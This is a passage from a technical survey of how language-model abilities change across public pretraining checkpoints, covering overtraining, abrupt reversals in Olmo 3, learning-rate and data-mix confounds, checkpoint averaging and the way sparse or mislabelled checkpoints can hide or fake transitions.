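Pretraining for longer can also make the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 1B checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the one from 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval (which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to a reference model's)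 and by about 2% on ARC. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint then performed at roughly the level of one with half as much pretraining.

They call this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss was only two or three percent. The loss also depended on the task. When they fine-tuned OLMo 1B to answer questions about images, its scores on those questions kept improving with more pretraining, while its scores on some language benchmarks fell.

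#### Controlled experiments

Public checkpoints of one run differ in learning rate as well as token count. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained their own models with 15M to 90M parameters on budgets of 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. Their main example, a 30M model, was trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter, a range that includes OLMo 1B's ratio.

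They then disturbed the weights θ of the finished models by adding random noise of a fixed size:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε ∼ N(0, γ²Σ)

Here γ sets the strength of the noise and Σ is the covariance of the weights at initialisation, so the noise doesn't grow with the trained weights. The same noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. At first, further pretraining improved the model by more than it increased the damage, but past some point the disturbed model got worse as pretraining continued. Stronger noise made this happen earlier.

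Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Even when the learning rate was chosen to give the best results on the new task, the longest-trained 30M models ended up worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, and worse at the new task on two. A smaller learning rate can preserve what the model knew, but it may keep the model from learning the new task well. Whether extra pretraining helps therefore depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer.

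A two-layer linear network shows why sensitivity might build up. Such a network learns the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first. Suppose that pattern n has strength σₙ, the network has width d and noise of strength γ disturbs its weights. Learning pattern n changes the disturbed network's loss by

ΔL ≥ (2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

Learning a pattern of strength σₙ lowers the loss by σₙ² because the network predicts better, but noise can then damage the new pattern, which raises the loss. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by at most 3 overall, and one of strength 1 by at most 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 0.4 raises it by at least 0.04. A long run eventually reaches patterns so weak that learning them raises the loss. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task, but only for linear networks.

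#### How far this applies to larger models

They saw no such effect in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that may be too few for it to appear. The effect in OLMo 1B started at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. A 7B model would need 17.5 trillion tokens to reach that ratio, and this one had only about 430 per parameter. However, nobody has established that tokens per parameter sets the threshold, and the 7B result is also consistent with the effect occurring only in small models.

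An earlier study of the same OLMo 1B run found a plateau instead of a decline. Sun and Dredze (2024, *Amuro & Char*) fine-tuned its checkpoints on several tasks, which fell into two groups. On HellaSwag and similar tests, the model improved during pretraining until about step 342,000 (1.4 trillion tokens), and fine-tuning didn't help at any checkpoint. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the model never improved without fine-tuning, but later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after fine-tuning. So the model had been learning something useful that testing it without fine-tuning didn't reveal. The benefit of fine-tuning stopped growing at about step 424,000 (1.7 trillion tokens).

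Sun and Dredze conclude that stopping pretraining early needn't harm the fine-tuned model. They used different tasks from Springer and colleagues, and their instruction tuning used a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁶, near the bottom of the range Springer and colleagues tried. The low learning rate may be why they found a plateau. In both studies, the last trillion tokens did little for the fine-tuned model, but both examined the same run, which is also the main run in the study of knowledge entropy. Sun and Dredze list the single small model and the lack of repeated training runs among their limitations.

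### Sudden reversals in Olmo 3 and Apertus

In those studies, extra pretraining has a gradual effect, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report abilities that disappear and return within a few thousand steps in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They tested the 7B and 32B Olmo 3 models and the 8B and 70B Apertus models, which trained on 9 to 90 times their Chinchilla-optimal budgets. Olmo 3 32B is at the low end, and Apertus 8B must be at the high end, with roughly 1,800 tokens per parameter.

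Their tests check whether a model does the task or follows a misleading pattern in the prompt. In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run in order from 1 to 32, followed by 68 − 62. The correct answer is 6, but the next number in the series is 33. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. A score of 0% therefore means that the model gives the answer that continues the series a higher probability every time, whereas guessing would score about 50%.

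Olmo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. These checkpoints are about 2,400 steps apart.

Other tests produced similar swings:

- With examples that label positive film reviews "negative" and the reverse, the large models sometimes followed the flipped labels and sometimes their usual meaning. On long reviews, the small models nearly always kept to the usual meaning.
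- In a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Olmo 3 7B mostly gave the intuitive wrong answer, 10 cents, while the 32B model alternated between that and the correct 5 cents.
- Given 90 harmless-looking biographical facts about Hitler, Olmo 3 32B named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. Its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. This test has only five questions, so a change on a few of them could produce the whole swing.

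The work first appeared as a blog post in May 2026, and the current version is a preprint from September. Neither version reports peer review, and there is no known independent replication. The Apertus results are a partial, coarse replication by the same team. Apertus has just over 40 public checkpoints, which are on average hundreds of billions of tokens apart, too far to reveal a reversal as short as the one in Olmo 3 32B.

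#### What the controls rule out

Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment, maths problems and general knowledge, stayed stable throughout pretraining, so not every score jumps around at these checkpoints. The swings also remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so they don't come only from counting a near tie as a win or a loss.

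The data mix is another possible explanation. Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from the main pretraining phase, in which the text is randomly shuffled, and excluded those from mid-training and long-document training.

They also tested whether single weight updates caused the swings. They took an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint, restored Adam's running averages and trained for one more step on random pretraining text. The answer probabilities hardly moved, even at a learning rate of 0.01. The model therefore doesn't flip with every update, but 2,400 updates separate two neighbouring checkpoints, and many small changes in one direction can add up to a large one. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

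#### Limited capacity and its rivals

Wen and colleagues propose that the circuits that solve a task compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training. The text in each stretch of pretraining may then determine which circuits prevail. Their blog post makes the claim more firmly, describing the two kinds of behaviour as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", a phrase missing from the preprint. They did not look inside the network at the checkpoints before and after a reversal in either version, so they infer the circuits from the model's answers.

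Larger models solve the real task more often, which fits the idea of limited capacity. But this advantage disappears when the researchers compare models at equal training compute instead of equal token counts, so it may come from extra compute rather than extra capacity.

An experiment on training data supports the other half of the explanation. The researchers continued training an intermediate Olmo 3 32B checkpoint on three kinds of text. The model kept switching between the series and the arithmetic when trained on randomly chosen pretraining text. It settled on the series when trained on text that had favoured the series in the original run, and on the arithmetic when trained on text that had favoured the arithmetic. Data can therefore steer the behaviour, at least on this one test. It is less clear why shuffled data would do so by accident, since two random samples of 20 billion tokens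 should be almost alike. Chance could matter if the relevant text is very rare, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The reversals may also be specific to particular kinds of prompt, rather than signs that the whole model has switched modes. A checkpoint in a pattern-following mode should fail many of the tests together. But scores on two datasets of film reviews with flipped labels had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on sentiment datasets had almost no correlation with scores on topic datasets. Only scores on two paraphrased versions of the same dataset rose and fall together, though the correlations were higher in larger models.

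The remaining, simpler explanation is that a moderate shift in how strongly the model follows number series could change its answers to all 494 arithmetic problems at once, because they all have the same kind of tempting wrong answer. If the log odds of the correct answer over the tempting one moved from +2 to −2, the probability of the correct answer would drop from 88% to 12%, counting only those two. Chang and colleagues found in their 124M models that the loss on individual texts can suddenly rise or fall while the average loss falls smoothly. On an ordinary benchmark, such changes largely cancel out because they affect different questions in different directions. Such a shift would explain why the special tests swing while ordinary benchmarks don't, without competition between circuits.

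Recording the log odds for each problem at closely spaced checkpoints would help decide between these accounts. Repeating a stretch of training from the same checkpoint, with the text in a different order, would show whether the reversals depend on the data.

#### Choosing a checkpoint

If the swings are real, the last checkpoint isn't necessarily the best one to fine-tune. Wen and colleagues picked two Olmo 3 32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. After fine-tuning on maths, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%. After general fine-tuning that included some safety examples, the earlier one was also more robust (53% against 21%) to attacks in which the user writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model. It also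 beat the final pretraining and mid-training checkpoints.

Olmo 3 32B has far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo 1B had when its fine-tuned scores began to fall, so the two results may have different causes, which would need different remedies. If sensitivity builds up steadily, a developer should stop earlier or fine-tune more gently. If the model fluctuates, stopping earlier could land on a bad checkpoint, so the developer would have to test several. Wen and colleagues looked for a signal that would identify good checkpoints with little compute, trying RankMe and several gradient-based measures, among others. When they chose the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with performance on their tests were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers selected in the same way reached about 0.4.

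## Which changes come from the learning-rate schedule and the data mix?

Two checkpoints from the same run differ in more than the amount of text the model has trained on. The learning rate has usually changed between them, and in newer suites the kind of text may have changed too. A higher score at the later checkpoint can reflect these settings as well as further learning. How serious the problem is depends on the recipe:

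- Pythia uses one shuffled mix of text throughout. Its learning rate rises until about step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens) and then falls along a cosine curve until the end of the run.
- OLMo 2 changes both. Ai2 planned the 7B model's cosine decay over 5 trillion tokens but stopped it at 4 trillion, when the learning rate was about 19% of its peak. Mid-training then lowered it in a straight line to zero over 50 billion tokens of selected text.
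- Olmo 3 adds a third phase after mid-training, on long documents, so the length of the texts changes as well.

### Warm-up and the early transitions

Adam's steps scale with the learning rate, so checkpoints the same number of steps apart differ more when the rate is high. PolyPythias reports this pattern in the subspace angle between successive checkpoints, which peaked around step 2,000, at the end of warm-up, and then fell roughly in line with the learning rate. The fall could mean that the model's representation of grammar was settling, or only that its weights were moving less.

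Extra seeds don't help to show whether the learning-rate schedule causes a change. All ten PolyPythias runs of a given size follow the same schedule, so a change that the schedule causes will come at the same step in every run. It is therefore hard to use PolyPythias alone to check Fehlauer and colleagues' warning that warm-up may have produced artefacts in their four phases.

To test the effect of warm-up, Belrose and colleagues retrained Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M with a warm-up of 14,300 steps (30 billion tokens), a tenth of the run. This didn't consistently change the overall shape of the loss curves on unigram and bigram text, so the early fall and rise in those curves probably doesn't depend on the usual short warm-up. The test covered one measure in two very small models, and it doesn't show whether a longer warm-up would delay induction heads or the divergence between seeds.

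Learning-rate decay can't explain everything in this period either. Most probe scores in PolyPythias level off by step 10,000 (21 billion tokens), when the learning rate is still about 99% of its peak.

### Why a lower learning rate lowers the loss

A simplified case shows how the loss can fall without further learning. Suppose that the loss depends on a single weight w as ½λw², so that the best value is 0. Each gradient comes from one batch and therefore contains random noise ε with variance s². A step of plain gradient descent is

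w ← w − η(λw + ε)

The noise keeps knocking the weight away from 0. After many steps, the average loss above the minimum settles at

excess loss = ηs² / (2(2 − ηλ)) ≈ ηs² / 4

Halving the learning rate η roughly halves this excess, although the weight was already hovering around its best value.

Real networks are far more complicated, but the Marin team interprets the loss of its 8B model in a similar way. It calls the part of the loss that comes from this jitter the "hill" and the slower progress underneath the "river". The team trained the model on about 12.7 trillion tokens and changed the learning rate and the training text several times, without a fixed plan.

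Between 3.78 and 4.78 trillion tokens, Marin lowered the learning rate tenfold in what the team calls a cooldown. It then raised the rate to its old level over 2,000 steps (25 billion tokens). The loss jumped and settled only slightly below where it had been before the cooldown. Most of the improvement in loss during the cooldown had apparently come from the lower learning rate. However, the team switched to different text at the same time, so the two levels aren't strictly comparable.

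The end of the run gives cleaner evidence. After a second cooldown, Marin held the learning rate at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for another 0.3 trillion tokens and kept the other settings the same. The loss had been falling steadily, but its curve then flattened sharply.

A cooldown can also raise the loss. On a side branch, the Marin team lowered the learning rate a further tenfold over about 100 billion tokens, and the training loss slowly rose. The team traced the rise to excessive growth in the output layer's weights and fixed it with z-loss, a small penalty on large output scores. A researcher who had only the checkpoints could have mistaken the rise for forgetting.

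*2 OLMo 2 Furious* shows how the learning rate can distort comparisons between runs. Ai2 trained 7B models at four peak learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 12 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rates gave a lower loss at first, but the lower rates overtook them later, well after 200 billion tokens for the two lowest. Ai2 then continued training each model from its checkpoint at 300 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. All four ended at almost the same loss and averaged between 62.5 and 64.1 on nine multiple-choice tasks. Before this annealing, their ranking by loss had mostly reflected their learning rates.

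### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

If the weights jitter around a good point, the average of several checkpoints should lie closer to that point than any one of them. In the one-weight example, averaging N independent positions divides the excess loss by N. Averaging should help a lot at a high learning rate and very little once the rate has fallen.

*Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Villanova 2B, a multilingual model with checkpoints every 4 billion tokens. At three points in training, it compared a branch with a constant learning rate to one whose learning rate had decayed. The table gives average accuracy on reasoning and multilingual benchmarks for the last checkpoint alone and for the plain average of 15 checkpoints.

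| Tokens | Constant rate | Constant rate, averaged | Decayed rate | Decayed rate, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 629B | 52.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,342B | 53.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| 2,306B | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Averaging added 1.6 or 1.7 points at the constant rate and 0.1 to 0.4 after the decay. It also recovered most of the decay's gain, and all of it at 629 billion tokens. We would expect this if the decay mainly removes jitter. The match gets worse later in the run, perhaps because the developers also switched to better text in their annealing phases.

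Averaging checkpoints before the learning-rate decay didn't give the model a lasting advantage. Curci and colleagues got a result of 53.9 when they began the decay from an averaged model, compared with 53.7 from the last checkpoint. After they averaged the checkpoints within each decay, the run that began from the last checkpoint was slightly ahead.

One proposed explanation for the smaller gains from averaging is that the checkpoints were too similar. The distance between checkpoints 8 billion tokens apart stayed roughly constant while the learning rate was constant and approached zero as the rate decayed. This distance had a correlation of 0.93 with the gain from averaging. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because the learning rate drives the distance and may affect the gain in other ways. But adding small random noise to the checkpoints before averaging improved the result by up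 to 0.4 points after a decay and not at all at the constant rate.

The gain from averaging checkpoints also declines in the public suites, although Pythia and Olmo 3 have no long stretch at a constant learning rate. Averaging five checkpoints of Pythia-12B added 0.9 points at 125 billion tokens and nothing at 300 billion. For Olmo 3 7B, the gain was 1.1 points at 1.2 trillion tokens and zero at 5.9 trillion.

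SmolLM3 allows a cleaner comparison because its first phase has a constant learning rate. Its average accuracy was 58.2 near the end of that phase, at 8.1 trillion tokens, and 60.2 after the final decay, at 11.1 trillion. Averaging five checkpoints at the earlier point added 1.3 points, about two-thirds of the later gain, with no further training. Some of the progress over those 3 trillion tokens may therefore come from the weights settling as the learning rate fell, rather than from further learning. Curci and colleagues could not test this as closely as on Villanova because SmolLM3's checkpoints are 94 billion tokens apart.

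### What a change of text does

Mid-training produces some of the steepest rises in benchmark scores in any checkpoint suite. It took up about 1% of the OLMo 2 7B run, yet accuracy rose from 24.1% to 67.5% on the GSM8K maths problems, but only from 81.3% to 83.8% on HellaSwag. The final 7B model is an average of three mid-training runs, so averaging accounts for some of the gain. However, the 1B model's GSM8K score rose from 3.3% to 43.8% without averaging.

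To find out how much of this came from the new text, Ai2 took the 7B checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens and trained copies of it for another 50 billion tokens each. Every copy had the same falling learning rate, and only the training text varied.

| Text for the last 50B tokens | Multiple-choice tasks | Generative tasks | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
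| The original pretraining mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web text, with code and reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web text, reference works and maths | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| The same with instruction data | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Annealing on the original mix gave 4.4 of the 6.1 points that the best mixes gained on multiple-choice tasks. It didn't improve maths, where the score fell by 1.5 points, or three of 200 questions. The maths gains with other mixes came from their new text. The copies of the model also trained on 50 billion more tokens, which could have helped a little, but the comparison has no copy trained at a constant learning rate to measure that.

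In a smaller test, only 576 million tokens, about a third of them maths, raised the maths score from 28.5 to 63.5. At the 7B model's usual batch size, that is roughly 140 steps, a small fraction of the gap between most public checkpoints. The maths text included the GSM8K training questions and thousands of variations on them with different numbers. The format of the text also affected the score. Word problems with answers written as computer code left it at 25.0, while a version rewritten as ordinary prose raised it to 65.5.

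A plot of GSM8K accuracy along the OLMo 2 checkpoints would therefore show an abrupt transition whose date Ai2 chose.

Changes in the training text can also raise or lower the loss. Marin's loss on C4, a standard collection of web text, rose considerably during the first cooldown and fell a lot during the second. The learning rate fell both times, but the web text in the training data came from different sources. The Marin team attributes the contrast to how those sources format their text, but didn't investigate this. The second cooldown also reached a lower learning rate and used larger batches and z-loss.

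At step 200,000 (0.84 trillion tokens), Marin doubled the length of its regular brief cooldowns. The loss then dropped on C4 and Wikipedia but rose on text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The team found that the loss rose because some of the test texts ended with a space, which Marin's training text never did, and the longer cooldown made the model assign an even lower probability to that space.

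### Designs that separate the causes

The cleanest design would start four copies from one checkpoint and combine a constant or falling learning rate with old or new text. The experiments above cover all four combinations, but in three different models:

| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | Villanova 2B, main run | Marin 8B, side runs after the first cooldown |
| Falling learning rate | OLMo 2 7B, copy on the original mix | OLMo 2 7B, copies on selected mixes |

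Marin's side runs kept the low learning rate reached in the first cooldown. GSM8K accuracy rose from 50.9% to 61.1% with added maths text. Adding FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, left MMLU almost unchanged, at 65.1% compared with 65.3%. Curci and colleagues kept the schedule fixed and varied the text in three annealing runs of Villanova 2B, whose final scores were between 56.7 and 57.1.

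Because no single model covers all four combinations, it isn't clear whether the two effects add up. The OLMo 2 results hint that they may not. Ai2 annealed two versions of the model, with different peak learning rates, on the same selected text. Their average scores on the nine multiple-choice tasks differed by only 0.1 points, but the version with the higher peak rate scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K. Ai2 says this needs more study.

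Researchers can also train separate models. Springer and colleagues did this on a small scale, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of each token budget. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1B and 4B parameters from scratch to study choices in pretraining, continued pretraining on one domain, and fine-tuning. They report diminishing returns from excessive pretraining and stress that developers need to limit forgetting when they continue pretraining on a single domain. A benchmark in that domain would not measure this forgetting.

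The effects of Olmo 3's later phases are harder to isolate. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues drew their Olmo 3 learning curves from the first phase alone, as Wen and colleagues did for the reversals. This keeps later changes in the training text from affecting their results, but leaves the effects of those changes unmeasured.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four measures of how much a model shares its representations across languages. It covered 21 finished models, plus checkpoints from BLOOM and all three phases of SmolLM3. The measures disagreed, apparently because activations tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which affects some measures more than others. If a change of training phase widened or narrowed that cone, the more sensitive measures could jump even if the model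 shared its representations as much as before.

Pythia's later boundaries also remain unexplained. Its learning rate falls fastest around step 72,500 (152 billion tokens). The third transition in most of the training maps comes near that point, as do the shift in generated text at 168 billion tokens and the first effect of frequent mentions on factual answers at 136 billion. These changes may be unrelated to the schedule. Retraining one of the smaller models with the original seed and data order, but with a constant learning rate after warm-up, would show which of them still occur and when.

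## What can the spacing of checkpoints hide?

A checkpoint suite shows a training run only at the steps where its developers saved a copy. From step 1,000 onwards, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart. Suppose an ability appears over 0.5 billion tokens (about 240 steps), starting at step 1,300. The model fails a test of the ability at step 1,000 and passes it at step 2,000. A researcher would get the same two scores if the ability had appeared in a single step or grown steadily over the whole interval. The scores show only that the change took at most 2.1 billion tokens.

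*Copying Before Suppression* reports a real case involving one attention head in Pythia-160M, using the test sentences that mention "Ann" twice and should end in "Tom". In the finished model, this head attends to the second "Ann" and lowers the score of "Ann" as the next word.

| Step | Tokens | Attention to the second "Ann" | Effect on the score of "Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1B | 0.047 | −0.005 |
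| 1,000 | 2.1B | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 4.2B | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 6.3B | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 10.5B | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The effect on the output clearly grew over a long period, because it was still increasing after step 5,000. The attention seems to have jumped, but nearly all of the rise falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, so it could have taken anywhere from one step to a thousand.

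A change can also happen before the first trained checkpoint. The early-training checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B are 1,000 steps apart, like most of Pythia's, but there are none between the untrained model and step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). Pythia's unigram period is over by step 256 (0.54 billion tokens), and it is visible only because Pythia has extra checkpoints before step 1,000. If OLMo 2 goes through the same period at a similar point, its checkpoints miss all of it, as do those of MultiBERTs, which start at step 20,000.

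The OLMo 2 set also comes from a re-run. Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training* model card lists four checkpoints that the re-run shares with the official run, at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Researchers can compare the last three pairs to see how far the two runs have diverged.

### The same model without its first checkpoints

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested directly how much missing early checkpoints can change a result. They studied the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's last activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has one row of numbers, w, for each token, and the score of token v is

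score(v) = h · wᵥ

where h is the activation vector after the last layer. Both h and w change during training, so a prediction can improve because of either. After 1,000 steps, Pythia-1B prefers "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". With the same activations and the finished model's unembedding, the preferred word is "are".

He and colleagues tracked the unembedding at 32 checkpoints with a crosscoder. Bayazit and colleagues had used crosscoders on activations, but this one takes the weights as input, so it needs no text. Each feature again has its own direction at every checkpoint, and the direction's length measures how strongly the feature acts at that point in training. He and colleagues divided each feature's lengths by their maximum and sorted the resulting curves into types. One type, the early-decaying feature, is strong within the first few dozen steps and clearly weaker from step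 3,000 onwards.

A crosscoder can miss early-decaying features if its first checkpoint comes too late in training. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features were early-decaying, but the share fell to 0.02% when He and colleagues fitted a new crosscoder to the same model using 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards. A late start may also explain why OLMo 2 7B had almost none, since its checkpoints in the study start at step 150, or about 0.6 billion tokens (the 1 billion usually given for this checkpoint is a rounded figure). Another possible explanation is that its unembedding develops differently.

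Early features were still declining after step 256, but a crosscoder fitted only to the later checkpoints didn't separate out that decline. When He and colleagues kept the original crosscoder and classified only the part of each curve after step 256, 25.4% of the features still counted as early-decaying. In the refitted crosscoder, 91% of features were strongest at the first of the later checkpoints and never fell below half that strength.

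The share of early-decaying features depends on the crosscoder's settings. Three sizes of crosscoder for Pythia-1B found 24%, 34% and 41%, but a fall to 0.02% is far outside that range. The test means that the absence of early-decaying features is not evidence of a difference between the two models, but it doesn't show that they develop in the same way. Most OLMo 2 7B features peak late in training, unlike those of the late-start Pythia crosscoder.

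Wide spacing between checkpoints can also hide small shifts in timing. He and colleagues trained four 31M models on 10 billion tokens each and saved checkpoints mostly each time the step count doubled. Across three of the runs, they varied the unembedding's learning rate, and each fourfold increase moved the median feature's peak one checkpoint earlier, from step 128 to 64 and then to 32. In the fourth run, they halved the warm-up, and the peak stayed at step 64. With checkpoints this far apart, a small effect of the warm-up could easily leave the peak at the same checkpoint.

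### A dip between two checkpoints

*Detection Without Suppression* reports that models from 70M to 1.4B parameters got worse at the repeated-name task before they got better, in 15 training runs from two model families. For a while, they preferred the wrong name and scored below chance. During this dip, Pythia-160M chose the right name 41% of the time, although a probe on its activations could tell with 99% accuracy whether a name was a repeat. A probe on the untrained model already reached about 89%, so the 99% shows less about what the model learned than it seems to.

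A stronger test replaced the activations at the second "Ann" with those from a sentence without the repetition. This raised the score of "Tom" relative to "Ann" by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after the recovery. Information about the repetition therefore made the model's predictions worse during the dip and better after the recovery.

Among the released Pythia-160M checkpoints, the lowest point is at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens). If the dip has a single low point, it could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, therefore trained a new copy for 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens). They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 after that, for a total of about 100, compared with Pythia's 21 over the same stretch. In the new run, the lowest point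 came at step 2,850 (6.0 billion tokens).

Checkpoints every 1,000 steps would have placed that low point at step 2,000 or step 3,000. They would also have made the dip look too shallow, because the lowest saved checkpoint is almost never the true minimum. This may explain some of the variation in dip depth between PolyPythias seeds, because some runs' low points may lie nearer to a checkpoint than others'.

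The new run can't show when the original reached its low point. It has the same architecture and peak learning rate as the deduplicated Pythia-160M, but a different seed. Its loss on held-out text stays within 0.056 of the original's from step 2,000 onwards, but the difference is 0.287 at step 1,000, so the two runs differ most just before the released model's low point. Dahiya and Blondin also list a cosine schedule and a length of 10,000 steps. If the learning rate decayed over those 10,000 steps instead of Pythia's 143,000, it would have roughly halved by step 5,000, when Pythia's had hardly fallen.

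A suite can miss a dip like this completely. If OLMo 2 1B had a similar dip between 2 and 6 billion tokens, its official checkpoints at steps 0 and 10,000 (21 billion tokens) would show only an improvement. The early-training set could show the dip, because it has checkpoints at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens.

In general, if the checkpoints are a distance d apart, a dip of length D < d falls on a checkpoint with probability

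P = D / d

assuming that it is equally likely to start anywhere. A dip of 0.5 billion tokens has a 24% chance of showing up in Pythia after step 1,000. A dip of 20 billion tokens, about the length of the reversals in Olmo 3, would have a 21% chance of showing up in SmolLM3, whose checkpoints are 94 billion tokens apart.

### Logarithmic axes and uneven gaps

Researchers often plot checkpoints on a logarithmic axis, which gives each tenfold increase in tokens the same width. This makes early training visible but squeezes late changes together. Pythia's run covers about 5.2 powers of ten, from step 1 to step 143,000. A change between 0.1 and 0.2 billion tokens therefore takes up 6% of the axis, the same as a change between 100 and 200 billion, even though the later change lasts a thousand times longer and fills a third of the run.

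A logarithmic axis can also create the appearance of a sudden start. Suppose that a test score follows

score = 100 · (1 − e^(−n/10))

where n is the number of tokens in billions. The score rises fastest at the very beginning and slows down from then on.

| Tokens | Score | Points gained per billion tokens since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1B | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10B | 63.2 | 6.0 |
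| 100B | 100.0 | 0.4 |

The first row counts from zero. On a logarithmic axis, this curve stays close to zero for a long time, climbs steeply from about 1 billion tokens and then levels off. It looks like a transition between two stages, but the formula is the same throughout. Plotting the gain per token as well would show this.

The distortion doesn't undermine every result from logarithmically spaced checkpoints. Fehlauer and colleagues found their four phases in PolyPythias with such a series. The two sharp phases fall within the first 4.2 billion tokens, where a logarithmic axis makes changes look slower than they were, so the axis doesn't explain their sharpness. The final, slow phase covers about 99% of the run. Sudden changes late in a run deserve more suspicion, because the axis makes late changes look faster than they were.

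Holmström and colleagues describe an abrupt phase transition in how much the 1.1B BLOOM model shares its representations across languages. One of their measures rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between consecutive checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 100,000, and a second rose in the same interval. If the model's 600,000 steps cover its roughly 340 billion tokens evenly, the gap is about 50 billion tokens, or a seventh of the run. The shared interval is weak evidence that the two measures rose together, since either could have risen tens of billions of tokens before the other.

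Where a period of change appears to start and end can also depend on which checkpoints were saved. When He and colleagues looked for the period in which Pythia's unembedding changes most, 20 of their 21 crosscoders gave steps 512 to 1,621 (1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens). They considered only periods that start at a checkpoint and span half a power of ten, so there were few candidates in this part of the run. The chosen period contains just two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. The method also spreads any change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 evenly along the logarithmic axis, so about 70% of that change counts towards the chosen period, even if all of it happened at step 1,900. The result supports an early reorganisation, but not one that started and ended at exactly those steps.

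Uneven gaps between checkpoints can make change look sudden when it isn't. In He and colleagues' 31M runs, the training program saved an extra checkpoint near step 2,479 when an 11-hour computing slot ended. The interval before it was about 430 steps and the one after it about 1,600. In one run, the directions of the features seemed to rotate suddenly during the longer interval, which He and colleagues attribute to its length. Dividing each change by the number of tokens between checkpoints would reduce the distortion, though a quantity that moves back and forth won't change in proportion to the gap.

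### Files that aren't what their labels suggest

All these arguments assume that a checkpoint comes from the step in its name. Holmström and colleagues found that 10 of the 40 BLOOM checkpoints they downloaded were byte-identical to another checkpoint of the same model. They couldn't tell which step was correct, so they dropped both files of each pair.

| BLOOM model | Identical checkpoints | Checkpoints left out of 8 |
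|---|---|---|
| 560M | Steps 10,000 and 500,000 | 6 |
| 1.1B | None | 8 |
| 1.7B | Steps 1,000 and 10,000; steps 250,000 and 300,000 | 4 |
| 3B | Steps 200,000 and 250,000 | 6 |
| 7.1B | Steps 100,000 and 200,000 | 6 |

The duplicate pair from the 560M model could mislead the most. If both files hold the weights from step 500,000, the model seems to have learned nearly everything by step 10,000 and then lost much of it by step 100,000. If both hold the weights from step 10,000, it seems to forget late in training. Either error would look like a reversal, while identical neighbouring checkpoints, such as those in the 3B model, would look like a plateau. Comparing the files' checksums before an analysis finds such duplicates without running the model. Bayazit and colleagues' results on BLOOM-1B are probably unaffected, because the 1.1B model has no duplicates.

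Odd behavior can also be limited to a single checkpoint. He and colleagues found an example in Pythia-1B at step 116,000 (243 billion tokens). They combined activations from step 47,000 with unembeddings from other checkpoints. The loss was 2.50 with the unembedding from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. Activations from the end of training produced the same spike, but Pythia-160M showed no spike. They treat it as an anomaly of the released checkpoint. Running the same test on the public checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 would help show whether a single file is at fault or the model passed through an unusual state.

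### The smallest event each suite can resolve

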